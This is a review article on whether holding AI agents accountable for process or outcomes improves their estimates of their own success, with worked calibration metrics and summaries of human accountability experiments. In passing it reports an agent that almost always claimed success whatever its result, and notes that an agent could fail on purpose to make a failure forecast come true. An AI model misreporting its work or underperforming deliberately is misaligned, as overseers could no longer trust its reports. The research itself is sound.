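# Process and outcome accountability for AI agents' predictions of their own success

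## What it means to hold a predictor accountable, and how calibration is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands until it submits a solution. An agent's estimate of its chance of success at a task is a self-prediction, meaning a prediction of what the predictor itself will do or achieve. Current agents usually overestimate their chances. Psychologists have long studied whether people judge better when they must answer to someone for their judgements. We can likewise ask whether agents' estimates improve when they are held accountable for results, for their reasoning, or for both. No known experiment compares these arrangements for an agent's forecasts of its own actions, so any answer is largely an inference from experiments on accountable people and on language models' predictions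 about themselves.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe an engineer who needs to fix an error in an authentication service and asks how likely a coding agent is to succeed. The first estimate is 72%, because the issue is clear and the error message points directly to the problem. A check during the work gives 78%, and a review of the finished patch gives 92%, but the patch fails. The estimates come from separate agents built on the same underlying model as the agent doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues define P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", as the estimate such an agent gives with the information available when it is asked.

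A wrong number here has a price. A team could accept patches with high estimates automatically and send the rest to a human reviewer, and under that policy the failed patch goes straight into the product. Long tasks also use up time and money whether or not they succeed, so, as Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out, a good estimate before the start helps to decide whether to begin at all, and later ones whether to carry on. Often nothing else gives the failure away. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) covers an agent working in business software, where a malformed request produced an error message but a poor business decision usually did not. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, suboptimal or incorrect. (Better self-prediction is not purely a benefit. Barkan and colleagues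 note that an agent instructed to carry out a cyberattack is more dangerous if it can foresee which actions will fail, since a failed action can lead to detection.)

### Process, outcome and hybrid accountability

Accountability is the expectation that someone else will examine one's judgements, with consequences. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, divide it into several questions: who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. Psychologists generally use a definition that emphasises justification, in which a person expects that others may ask for reasons. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) takes this definition from a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock. People can also be accountable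 for judgements about themselves. *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, by Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, defined accountable people as those who expected to explain, justify and defend the grades they gave their own essays.

The main types of accountability differ in what people answer for. Under process accountability, people answer for how they reached a judgement, whatever happened afterwards. Under outcome accountability, they answer only for results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) adds that the examiner in a pure outcome system has no interest in how people reached those results. Hybrid accountability judges both. For the authentication bug, a process examiner would ask whether the agent read the failing code and considered what might go wrong in arriving at 72%. That assessment would stand even after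 the patch failed. An outcome examiner would look only at what happened.

In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) set out the dispute between the two camps and say that most real systems are hybrids, which weight process and outcome differently depending on the task. Supporters of process accountability argue that people control their methods but not their luck, so judging results rewards and punishes people for luck. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that rules about method become rituals and staff excuse poor results by saying they followed best practice, whereas pressure for results makes people look for methods that nobody has written down. Another complaint about outcome accountability is that it motivates people without guiding them, and Chang and colleagues quote an old comparison with shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

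Chang and colleagues rank versions of process accountability from tight to loose. At the tight end, rules specify each step of the job. At the loose end, which is common in laboratory experiments, participants know only that somebody will examine their reasons, and know as little as possible about what that person wants to hear. So when process accountability loses a comparison, its defenders can always say that the experimenters used a weak version, with vague or unsuitable guidelines. Supporters of outcome accountability can make excuses for its losses too. Chang and colleagues concede that "any comparison will be problematic".

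Patil and colleagues also criticise the older experiments for treating people differently depending on whether they answered for process or outcomes. People answering for their process typically expected an interview about their thinking, which may have signalled that the experimenters valued their contribution. People answering for outcomes sometimes just received a bonus for good results. This difference could explain part of the apparent advantage of process accountability. Small changes in wording, such as from "we ask that you explain" to "you will be required to explain", can matter too. Patil and colleagues were writing about people, but wording may also matter for language models, because their instructions consist only of words.

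### Success at the task and accuracy of the forecast

In forecasting research, "outcome" has an obvious meaning. Chang and colleagues studied forecasters who estimated, among other things, whether the World Health Organization would report a case of Ebola in the European Union by a given date. The forecasters could not influence the answer. Holding them accountable for outcomes meant scoring how close their probabilities came to what actually happened.

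When an agent predicts whether it will fix a bug, an examiner can hold it accountable for whether it fixes the bug or for how close its forecast was to what happened. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other, as the table shows for an agent that earns $1 for a success and loses $1 for a failure.

| What happened | Stated chance of success | Payment for the task | Squared error of the forecast (lower is better) |
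|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 90% | +$1 | 0.01 |
| Succeeded | 20% | +$1 | 0.64 |
| Failed | 90% | −$1 | 0.81 |
| Failed | 20% | −$1 | 0.04 |

The amounts in the payment column don't depend on the forecast, so an agent that gives itself a 20% chance of success and then fails still loses its dollar, even though it forecast well.

Barkan and colleagues used these payments in one of their experiments. They offered a model nine programming contracts in sequence, and each time asked it to estimate its probability of success and to accept or decline. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code worked and lost $1 if it did not. The model learned each result and its running profit. This is outcome accountability for success at the task, and the forecast affects the payment only through the decision to accept or decline. Accepting makes money on average whenever the true chance of success exceeds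 50%, so a model that puts its chance at 55% and one that puts it at 99% should both accept, and they earn the same. A model could therefore earn more without its stated probabilities becoming more accurate.

Scoring the forecast also has a weakness, because an agent can make a prediction of failure come true by failing on purpose. Someone forecasting an Ebola outbreak can't cause one. Tetlock and Mellers list self-fulfilling prophecies among the standard objections to scoring intelligence analysts on accuracy, but there the danger is that policy makers will make the prediction come true by acting on it.

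### Forms of accountability for a model

A language model can be held accountable through an instruction in the prompt, penalties and feedback within one session, or a reward during training. Each can in principle target results or reasoning. To target reasoning, for example, a prompt can require the model to defend its estimate, and a training reward can depend on the quality of its explanation.

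*An instruction in the prompt.* The prompt is the text a model receives before it responds. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models state a confidence target there, together with the penalty for a wrong answer: 1 point at a target of 50%, 9 points at a target of 90%. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns nothing. The penalty follows from the target. If the target is p, an error costs p/(1 − p). A model whose chance of being right is q then expects, from answering,

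q − (1 − q) × p/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(1 − p),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than p. The best policy is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the target and otherwise to abstain. The dollar contracts are the special case of a 50% target.

In the contract experiment, earlier contracts, submissions and results stayed in the model's context, the text it could draw on when the next offer came. The model was not retrained between offers, so anything it learned from a run of losses was in that text and would not carry over to a new session without it.

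A model can be held accountable for its predictions through the reward it receives in training. Reinforcement learning scores many of a model's answers and adjusts its internal parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The standard version for reasoning tasks uses a success-only reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and adds no penalty for confident error. They have the model state its confidence, then subtract the squared difference between that confidence and the success reward. This calibration reward depends on both whether the answer is correct and how close the stated confidence was to the result. A correct answer receives 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 20%, while a wrong answer receives −0.81 at 90% and −0.04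 at 20%.

"Accountability" can refer to a warning given to a student or to a reward signal, but a warning works by making a person expect to be examined, even if the examination never takes place. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, describe people who learn, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify their views to an audience whose opinions they do not know. These people often engage in "preemptive self-criticism", looking for objections a well-informed listener might raise and paying particular attention to evidence that does not fit. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, an experiment with professional regulators and students, likewise treats feeling accountable as expecting to have to explain and justify oneself.

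Training does not depend on the model expecting to be examined. It changes the model's parameters, and the change remains when no examiner is present and no prompt mentions one. A prompt is the closest counterpart to the warning, because it comes before the judgement and leaves the parameters unchanged. A change in the model's answers does not show whether anything like anticipation happens inside it.

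A training reward can fail to make a model follow the confidence target in its prompt. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, re-ran an earlier method that put the target in the prompt and applied the matching penalty for wrong answers in training. The resulting model abstained about equally often whatever the target. They traced the failure mainly to a step in the training algorithm, which samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and this step leaves them unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the results are again 1 and −1. The size of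 the penalty therefore has no effect in such a group. It has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division and rescaled the rewards to keep the large penalties from destabilising training. On their smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, raising the target from 10% to 90% then increased the abstention rate from about 19% to about 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to about 81%. The model therefore responded to the instruction, although its accuracy still fell short of the 90% the prompt asked for. Both methods put the target in the prompt, and the model followed it only after training in which rewards depended on the target. A prompt that announces a penalty is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model is accountable in a way that affects its behaviour.

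### One agent, 100 tasks

Whether accountability has improved a set of forecasts depends on how they are measured. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, gives a probability of success before each, and succeeds at 30.

A predictor is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If an agent gives every task a 70% chance of success but only 30% succeed, it is badly calibrated. Its overconfidence, the average stated chance minus the actual success rate, is 40 percentage points.

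The Brier score measures the quality of forecasts. It is the average, over all tasks, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so a lower score is better. If an agent states 70% for each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 30, each success adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 to the sum and each failure adds 0.7² = 0.49, so the score is (30 × 0.09 + 70 × 0.49)/100 = 0.37.

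If the agent instead gives 30% for every task, its score drops to 0.21 and its calibration is perfect. But the forecasts don't help anyone choose which bugs to delegate, because every bug gets the same number.

Finally, suppose the agent gives 60% for 40 of the tasks, of which 24 succeed, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 succeed. Calibration is again perfect, because 24 out of 40 is 60% and 6 out of 60 is 10%. The Brier score is 0.15. The improvement is in discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail.

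The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half. Giving every task the same estimate yields 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. In the 60%-or-10% case, the success has the higher estimate in about 62% of pairs and ties in another 34%, for an AUROC of 0.79. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so adding 30 points to each, making them 90% and 40%, doesn't change it.

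Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches the actual success rate, regardless of how well the forecasts rank the tasks. It is calculated by sorting forecasts into groups of similar confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), taking the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps in proportion to group size. ECE can reveal errors that cancel out when overconfidence is averaged across all tasks. For example, an agent that gave 0% to the 40 better tasks and 50% to the 60 worse ones would have an average forecast of 30%, equal to its actual success rate. It would show no overconfidence, but its ECE would be 0.48.

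The Brier score responds to level and separation together, and it splits into three terms:

Brier score = calibration term − discrimination term + base-rate term

The calibration term is the squared gap between each stated probability and the success rate of the tasks that received it, averaged over tasks. The discrimination term is the squared gap between the success rate of each group of tasks with the same stated probability and the overall success rate, also averaged over tasks. For the 60%-or-10% forecasts, the discrimination term is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06. The base-rate term is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the forecasts do not affect it.

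| Estimates given | ECE | AUROC | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every task | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 30% for every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 60% for 40 tasks, 10% for 60 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 90% for the same 40, 40% for the same 60 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

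The last row scores worse than a flat 30%, although the agent knows a good deal more about its tasks.

The base-rate term makes it risky to compare Brier scores between agents or sets of tasks. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and predicts a 95% chance of success on every task scores about 0.05, even though its predictions don't distinguish its successes from its failures. Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers could similarly inflate their analysts' accuracy scores by adding easy things to predict.

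An agent held accountable for its forecasts must be scored by a rule that rewards honesty. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and result, is proper. If the agent believes its chance of success is p and states q, its expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, at q = p. The absolute gap is not proper, because an agent that believes its chance is 30% expects a score of 0.42 if it states 30% but only 0.30 if it states 0%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not proper either, because an agent can score a perfect zero by stating its overall success rate for every task, including tasks it believes it can do.

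*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports AUROC, Brier score and ECE for several ways of estimating an agent's chance of success from its completed run. In one setting, a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, succeeded at 22.5% of command-line tasks. Recalibrated estimates based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words had a nearly perfect ECE of 0.006, but their AUROC was 0.482, no better than guessing. Their Brier score was 0.175, almost exactly the base-rate term of 0.225 × 0.775. Like the flat-30% agent's predictions, these estimates were well calibrated but didn't distinguish successes from failures. Selecting a method by ECE alone would still favor them over estimates read from the model's internal activity, which had a much worse ECE on the same tasks, 0.093, but a better AUROC, 0.727, and a better Brier score, 0.162.

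The opposite failure, good ranking with poor calibration, is at least as common. Of the methods Damani and colleagues tested on a set of factual questions, the probability a model assigned to the words of its answer had the best AUROC, 0.72, but an ECE of 0.36. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that when agents report their confidence in words, the scores help to rank tasks but should not be read as probabilities without recalibration.

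### Lowering every estimate versus telling tasks apart

Suppose the earlier agent, which gives every task a 70% chance of success, receives a stern instruction and then gives every task 30%. Its Brier score falls from 0.37 to 0.21 and its ECE from 0.40 to zero. These are large improvements by the usual measures of calibration, but the agent has learned nothing about which tasks it can do. Its scores improved because it succeeds 30% of the time, which matches its new forecast.

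Current agents are mostly overconfident, so nearly anything that makes them more cautious will improve their calibration. Showing that accountability improves self-prediction therefore also requires checking whether estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones. Kaddour and colleagues apply this test to a change of prompt and call it a decomposition into shift and signal. They compute how far each estimate moved, and the signal is the difference between the average movement on failures and on successes. If the agent that always estimates 70% switches to always estimating 30%, both averages are 40 points, so the signal is zero. If it instead switches to estimating 60% and 10%, as in the example, its estimates fall by an average of 20 points on successes and 49 points on failures, so the signal is 29 points.

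A second check is recalibration, which requires no accountability. Anyone with a record of an agent's past estimates and results can fit a curve that converts the stated numbers into realistic ones. If the converted old estimates do as well as the estimates made under accountability, the intervention has added nothing that recalibration could not.

Research on people has the same ambiguity. Tetlock and Boettger considered whether accountability changes how people think or only makes them avoid extreme predictions that would be hard to defend. They designed their experiment to distinguish the two. General caution would move every prediction towards the middle of the scale, whatever the evidence, while the effect of a change in thinking should depend on the evidence each person had seen.

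Lowering every estimate can still raise an agent's profit substantially. In this example, each of the 100 tasks is a contract that earns the agent $1 if it succeeds and loses it $1 if it fails, and the agent accepts whenever its estimate exceeds 50%. If it estimates 70% for every task, it accepts them all and loses $40. Lowering every estimate to 30% makes it decline them all and avoid the loss. If it instead estimates 60% for 40 tasks and 10% for the rest, it accepts the 40 and earns $8. Inflating those estimates to 90% and 40% doesn't change its profit, because it still accepts the same tasks. Caution alone accounts for $40 of the $48 difference between the initial loss and this profit, so a rise in profit is poor evidence that an agent has got better at telling which tasks it is likely to complete.

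Lowering the estimates also helps only while they are too high. If the agent succeeded at 80 of the 100 tasks instead of 30, lowering every estimate from 70% to 30% would worsen its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.41.

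## Early experiments: having to justify a judgement versus being scored on it

Tetlock and Kim (1987) reported an early experiment on accountable predictors in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*. They showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire. The participants then predicted how the same people had answered 16 other items, and reported how confident they were. Some participants knew that their responses would be anonymous. Others learned before they saw any answers that they would have to justify their responses. A late-warning group learned this only after seeing the 16 answers.

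People who knew from the start predicted more accurately than both of the other groups, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. Caution alone can't explain the greater accuracy, because lowering one's confidence does not correct a wrong prediction about somebody's answer. But greater accuracy can itself reduce overconfidence. If someone is 80% confident on average and their accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, their overconfidence falls from 20 points to 15 even though their confidence hasn't changed.

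Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, summarises this and related experiments by Tetlock: people who learned that they were accountable only after reading the evidence judged no differently from people who were not accountable at all. This is informative because the late group also had a reason to play safe when stating their views, but had read the evidence without expecting questions about it. They had presumably formed an impression of the test-taker before the warning came.

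Tetlock and Kim also rated participants' impressions of the test-takers for integrative complexity. One-sided descriptions score low, descriptions that distinguish several aspects of a person score moderately, and those that also relate the aspects to each other score high. People who knew from the start that they would be accountable gave more complex descriptions. According to Tetlock and Boettger, this statistically accounted for the gains in both accuracy and confidence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that accountability produced the gains, because the experimenters assigned accountability at random but could not assign complexity.

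### When more thought brings in irrelevant detail

If accountability works by making people consider more evidence, it should make their judgements worse when much of that evidence is useless. Tetlock and Boettger tested this with 160 students. In one task, participants predicted a student's grade average after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read facts that at least 80% of raters in a preliminary study had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Such facts tend to pull predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

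Accountable participants showed more dilution than unaccountable ones, even though the instructions had said that the information might not be useful. They also responded more strongly to additional relevant facts. The effect of accountability therefore depended on the evidence, which counts against the explanation that accountability made people more cautious in general. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability had made people use more information but had not made them better at judging which information was useful.

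Ruscio looked at accuracy and confidence separately, over many more predictions per person. He recruited 112 undergraduates and analysed the results of 106. The students used scores from a clinical personality test to predict how antisocial each of 100 men was, on a scale from 0 to 19. The accountable half expected to justify their strategy afterwards to other participants in a discussion the experimenter would record. The others believed that even the experimenter could not identify their responses.

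Participants received two or four good predictors, or two good predictors along with three or six weak ones, and Ruscio told them which were which. For each man, they gave a best guess and a range that they were 75% sure contained the true score. With appropriate confidence, about 75% of a participant's ranges would have contained it. The median participant's ranges contained it only 38% of the time, and the best participant's 62%. The ranges were on average 3.4 points wide, while a simple statistical model needed ranges of 9.8 points.

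Accountability made no difference to the accuracy of the best guesses. It did lead more of the ranges to contain the true score, but only among people who had received good predictors and no weak ones. With 106 people in eight groups, about 13 in each, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit in the other conditions. Ruscio also did not directly check whether participants felt accountable.

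The improvement probably came from accountable participants giving wider ranges overall, since their best guesses were no more accurate and they weighted the predictors no differently. There is also little sign that participants could tell which cases they were likely to get wrong. For the median participant, accountable or not, the correlation between the width of a range and the size of the error was −0.01. In Kaddour and colleagues' terms for agents, the benefit looks like shift (wider ranges overall) rather than signal (telling which cases are likely to be wrong).

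Accountability improved accuracy in Tetlock and Kim's experiment but not in Ruscio's, perhaps because thinking harder was less useful in Ruscio's task. His participants already knew which scores mattered and that higher scores meant more antisocial behaviour, so they could do well by adding up a few numbers. Ruscio suspected that the task was too easy to reveal a benefit. Tetlock and Kim's participants had to make sense of a set of answers that might not fit together, and paying more attention to inconsistencies may have helped them. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

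### Scoring people on the accuracy of their forecasts

Neither Tetlock and Kim nor Ruscio held anyone accountable for results alone. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates did in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), which reports three experiments. Participants judged how likely it was that other people held a particular attitude. Some were accountable for how they made these judgements, and others for how good the judgements were. The outcome was the accuracy of the judgements, since participants could not influence the attitudes they were judging.

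Process accountability made people use more of the available information, which helped only when that information was relevant. Tetlock and Boettger had found much the same thing. Outcome accountability made judgements less accurate and added scatter, which is variation in the stated probabilities that is unrelated to what happens.

Scatter in a predictor's estimates reduces accuracy even when they are right on average. An agent that succeeds at 30 of 100 tasks and gives each a 30% chance has a Brier score of 0.21. If it instead gives 10% to a random half of the tasks and 50% to the other half, and 15 tasks succeed in each half, its average estimate is still 30%. It therefore shows no overconfidence on average, and it is still no better than chance at telling successes from failures, but its Brier score worsens to 0.25. The extra 0.04 comes entirely from scatter and equals the squared distance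 of each estimate from the 30% average, (0.5 − 0.3)² or (0.1 − 0.3)².

Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen that suggests one reason people's judgements scatter more when they will be scored. The experimenters gave participants a simple additive rule for a prediction task. Participants who were accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow it, apparently because they hoped to do better. People who improvise from case to case instead of following a steady rule tend to give different answers to similar cases. Nobody has shown that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's participants did this, but it fits their results.

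In their third experiment, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that process accountability reduced overreaction to feedback. Overreaction also produces scatter. If one case has little to do with the next, a person who raises their estimates after every hit and lowers them after every miss is responding mostly to chance. An agent would make a comparable mistake if it lowered its estimate for a database task because it had just failed at an unrelated web design task. An experiment on people can't show whether process accountability would restrain an agent in the same way.

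### When accountability should improve thinking

In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock tried to explain why accountability helps in some experiments and not in others. They expect it to produce careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reach their judgements.

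Without these conditions, people have easier ways of dealing with an examiner. They can agree with the audience if they know what it believes, or look for reasons why they were right if they have already committed themselves. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people also need to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

Even careful thinking helps only when an error comes from overlooking relevant information or not paying attention to how one is deciding, according to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*. Accountability can't supply knowledge that a person lacks, and the dilution experiment shows that extra effort can make a judgement worse.

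Ruscio's experiment met most of these conditions. His participants knew in advance that they would have to explain their strategy, and they had no earlier position to defend. Yet the benefit was limited to confidence, and to the groups with only good predictors. The conditions seem to describe when accountability can help, but they don't guarantee that it will.

We can only infer how these conditions apply to an AI agent. Some are easy to imitate in a prompt. The prompt could tell the agent, before it reads the code, that it will have to justify its estimate, and could avoid hinting at the answer the prompt's writer hopes for. The condition about the source of the error is harder to assess. Suppose a coding agent reads a failing test, sees that the cause lies in a part of the project it has not examined, and still gives a 90% chance of success. It gave too little weight to information it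 had, so asking for reasons might help. If the agent instead doesn't know how often it succeeds at bugs of this type, it can't find out by reading the code more carefully and would need a record of its past results.

### Is process accountability better?

Hoffmann and colleagues summarize this literature in the usual way, saying that judging people on outcomes "usually seems to produce negative side-effects", while judging them on process can improve performance in a range of tasks. The early experiments support only part of this summary, because they had no group that answered only for accuracy. The experiments by Tetlock and Kim and by Ruscio compared people who had to justify their judgements with people who didn't. Their results can show that process accountability sometimes beats anonymity, but not whether it beats outcome accountability.

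Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared having to justify a judgement with being scored on it, but Patil and colleagues list their work among the experiments they criticise for treating the groups unequally, by interviewing one group and only offering the other a bonus. They also list it among the experiments that told outcome-accountable participants how their answers would be evaluated, which was by comparison with a statistical model's predictions. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same interview and payment, and vary only whether the interviewer asks about reasons or results.

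Patil and colleagues also doubt that the loose process accountability of the laboratory resembles the kind found in organisations. Participants may have considered several sides of a question because they did not know what the examiner wanted and so looked for a position they could defend to anyone. In an organisation with well-known procedures, employees can satisfy an examiner by following those procedures, including bad ones. Many ways of scoring an agent's reasoning would likewise use a fixed list of criteria. An agent that learned to meet those criteria would be more like the employees than like Tetlock and Kim's participants, so the favourable laboratory results would be weak grounds for expecting its estimates to improve.

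Some explanations for the harm done by outcome accountability may apply to language models better than others. Patil and colleagues report a suggestion that people who must answer for results become too stressed to think flexibly, while those who answer for process feel safe as long as they use a defensible method. There is no obvious reason to expect this of a language model. Another explanation, that outcome accountability motivates people without guiding them, could also apply to a model, at least when the demand for accuracy is only an instruction in a prompt.

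The experiments' short length is another limitation. Pressure for results can lead people to better methods only if they get repeated attempts and feedback. Ruscio's participants made the 100 predictions he analysed without learning whether any were right. A single laboratory session may be long enough for people to become erratic under pressure for results but too short for them to find better methods. In a later forecasting tournament that ran for ten months, people accountable for outcomes ended up more accurate than those accountable for process.

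The studies by Tetlock and Kim, by Ruscio, and by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also asked people to judge others rather than themselves. The participants had no record to defend and could not affect whether a prediction came true. By contrast, an agent that estimates its chance of fixing a bug usually then tries to fix it. Tetlock and Mellers cite Tetlock and Kim and Siegel-Jacobs and Yates as evidence that accountability can improve calibration, but also list cases in which it made people more defensive and more committed to failing courses of action. Those risks are easier to imagine for someone forecasting their own work than for someone guessing a stranger's answers to a questionnaire.

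Later experiments have found less benefit from process accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues found that having to justify the judgement process changed neither accuracy nor strategy. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, neither process nor outcome accountability reduced a bias in moral judgements. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found an advantage for process accountability over outcome accountability, but only in relatively simple tasks.

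## Whether the better kind of accountability depends on the task

By 2011 most direct comparisons of process and outcome accountability had found process accountability better. De Langhe and colleagues doubted that this held for every kind of judgement, because the earlier experiments had used tasks in which each piece of information shifts the answer in the same direction whatever the other pieces are. They therefore tested both kinds of accountability on such tasks and on tasks where the meaning of one piece of information depends on the others.

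*Contingencies*, De Langhe's doctoral thesis, contains the full article and describes the procedure. Students predicted how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers, on a scale from 0 to 8. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. After each of 120 predictions, the students saw the phone's actual popularity, so they could learn from experience. Before they started, half were told that an interviewer would ask how they had made their predictions, and that their evaluation would depend only on the quality of this justification. The others were told that their evaluation would depend only on the accuracy of their predictions, which was the "outcome" in this study.

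In the additive version of the task, popularity followed the formula

popularity = 1 + 3A + 2B + C + random noise,

where A, B and C stand for the three features and each is 0 or 1 (blue or red, for example). Changing A from 0 to 1 always adds 3 points. In the interacting version, the experimenters took the total T from this formula, without the noise, and set popularity at 7 − ⅔(T − 4)², again with noise. Changing A from 0 to 1 now raises popularity from 1 to 7 if B and C are both 0, and lowers it from 7 to 1 if both are 1. Averaged over all eight phones, no single feature makes any difference.

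In the additive version, process-accountable students made smaller errors than outcome-accountable students in both the first study (131 students) and the second (87 students). In the interacting version, the type of accountability made no detectable difference in either study. The third study, with 86 students, used only an additive task, this time with four features and a scale from 0 to 10. The average error was 1.38 under process accountability and 1.71 under outcome accountability.

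### Explicit rules and memory for past cases

De Langhe and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two ways of predicting a phone's popularity. People can work out what each feature contributes and add up the contributions, or they can remember similar phones and how popular those were. Adding works only if the features' contributions are in fact additive, but memory can work in both versions of the task. If process accountability had improved memory for past phones, it should also have helped in the version where features interact. They conclude that process accountability strengthens the use of explicit rules and leaves memory for past cases unchanged.

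Some of their other results fit this explanation. In the second study, the students also took a short version of Raven's matrices, which tests how well people find the rule behind a pattern of shapes. In the additive task, process accountability helped students with low scores on this test but made no difference to those with high scores, perhaps because they were already looking for rules. In the third study, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted mathematical models of both strategies to each student's predictions, and they attributed the gain in accuracy to more consistent use of rules.

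The evidence from the interacting version is weaker than it looks, because the students hardly learned that version. In the first study, someone who ignored the features and always guessed the average popularity would have had an error of about 2.3, before counting the random noise, and the students' average error was 2.35. The same calculation for the second study gives about 3.4, and the students' average was 3.41. Their errors shrank somewhat during the session, but if most people do little better than a constant guess, there is little chance of seeing a benefit from either type of accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about whether people approach this task by remembering cases or by searching in vain for additive rules.

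Independent replications are rare in this field. *Hour of Judgment* (Sluga, 2021) repeated the four-feature additive task at the same university. Process-accountable students again made smaller errors, but the difference was about half the original size, and its uncertainty interval included zero. Sluga also tried a version in which two of the four features were useless. Tetlock and Boettger's work on dilution suggests that process accountability should do worse there, because it makes people use irrelevant facts. Sluga found no sign that the effect of process accountability differed between the two versions.

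Unlike de Langhe and colleagues, Sluga also measured self-prediction. In the last part of the task, students estimated the probability that each of their predictions was within a set distance of the truth. They were overconfident except when they were least confident. Their Brier scores were no better under process accountability, and their calibration was similar. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found better calibration under process accountability, but their participants were accountable for the probabilities themselves. Sluga's students were accountable for their predictions about phones and didn't expect anyone to examine their confidence. A coding agent would be in much the same position if its user judged it on whether the patch works and asked for its chance of success only in passing.

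### Justifications demanded at random

Neither de Langhe and colleagues nor Sluga included a group without accountability, so their results can't show whether process accountability improves judgement or outcome accountability makes it worse. Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who had to justify their judgements with people who did not.

Their participants estimated the toxicity of insects, from 0 to 50 milligrams per litre, using pictures that varied in leg, antenna and wing length and in the number of spots. In training, they judged 25 insects ten times each and saw the correct answer each time. They then judged 15 new insects four times each without feedback. In the first experiment, with 144 participants, the toxicity formula added up the features and also the products of some of them. For one insect, the single features contributed 43 and the products 200, and dividing the total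 by 8.5 gave a toxicity of about 29. The second experiment, with 110 participants, used a purely additive formula.

Participants in the justification group had to explain their estimates on 20 of the 250 training trials, chosen at random. They were asked for each explanation only after they had given the estimate. The explanation had to let another person reproduce the estimate, and the closer that person came, the better the participant's chance of winning a voucher. In the first experiment, another group only stated how much each feature had contributed, so that the experimenters could separate the effect of justifying a judgement from the effect of putting it into words.

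Hoffmann and colleagues expected justification to push people towards explicit rules, which should make judgments less accurate when features multiply, as in the first experiment, and more accurate when they add up, as in the second. Neither effect appeared. On the new insects, the average error was 6.2 with justification and 5.5 in the control group in the first experiment, and 6.2 and 5.8 in the second. Statistical tests favoured no effect in the first experiment and no benefit in the second, where the data were about 11 times more likely if justification did not help than if it did. The differences between the groups' strategies were also too small to indicate a change. In the first experiment, a model based on remembered cases best described 49% of the justification group and 56% of the control group. In the second, a model based on rules best described 78% and 87%, contrary to the prediction.

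Hoffmann and colleagues also rated how much information each participant's justifications contained. These ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy at the end of training (correlations of −0.03 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second), so grading the explanations would have revealed very little about who was judging well.

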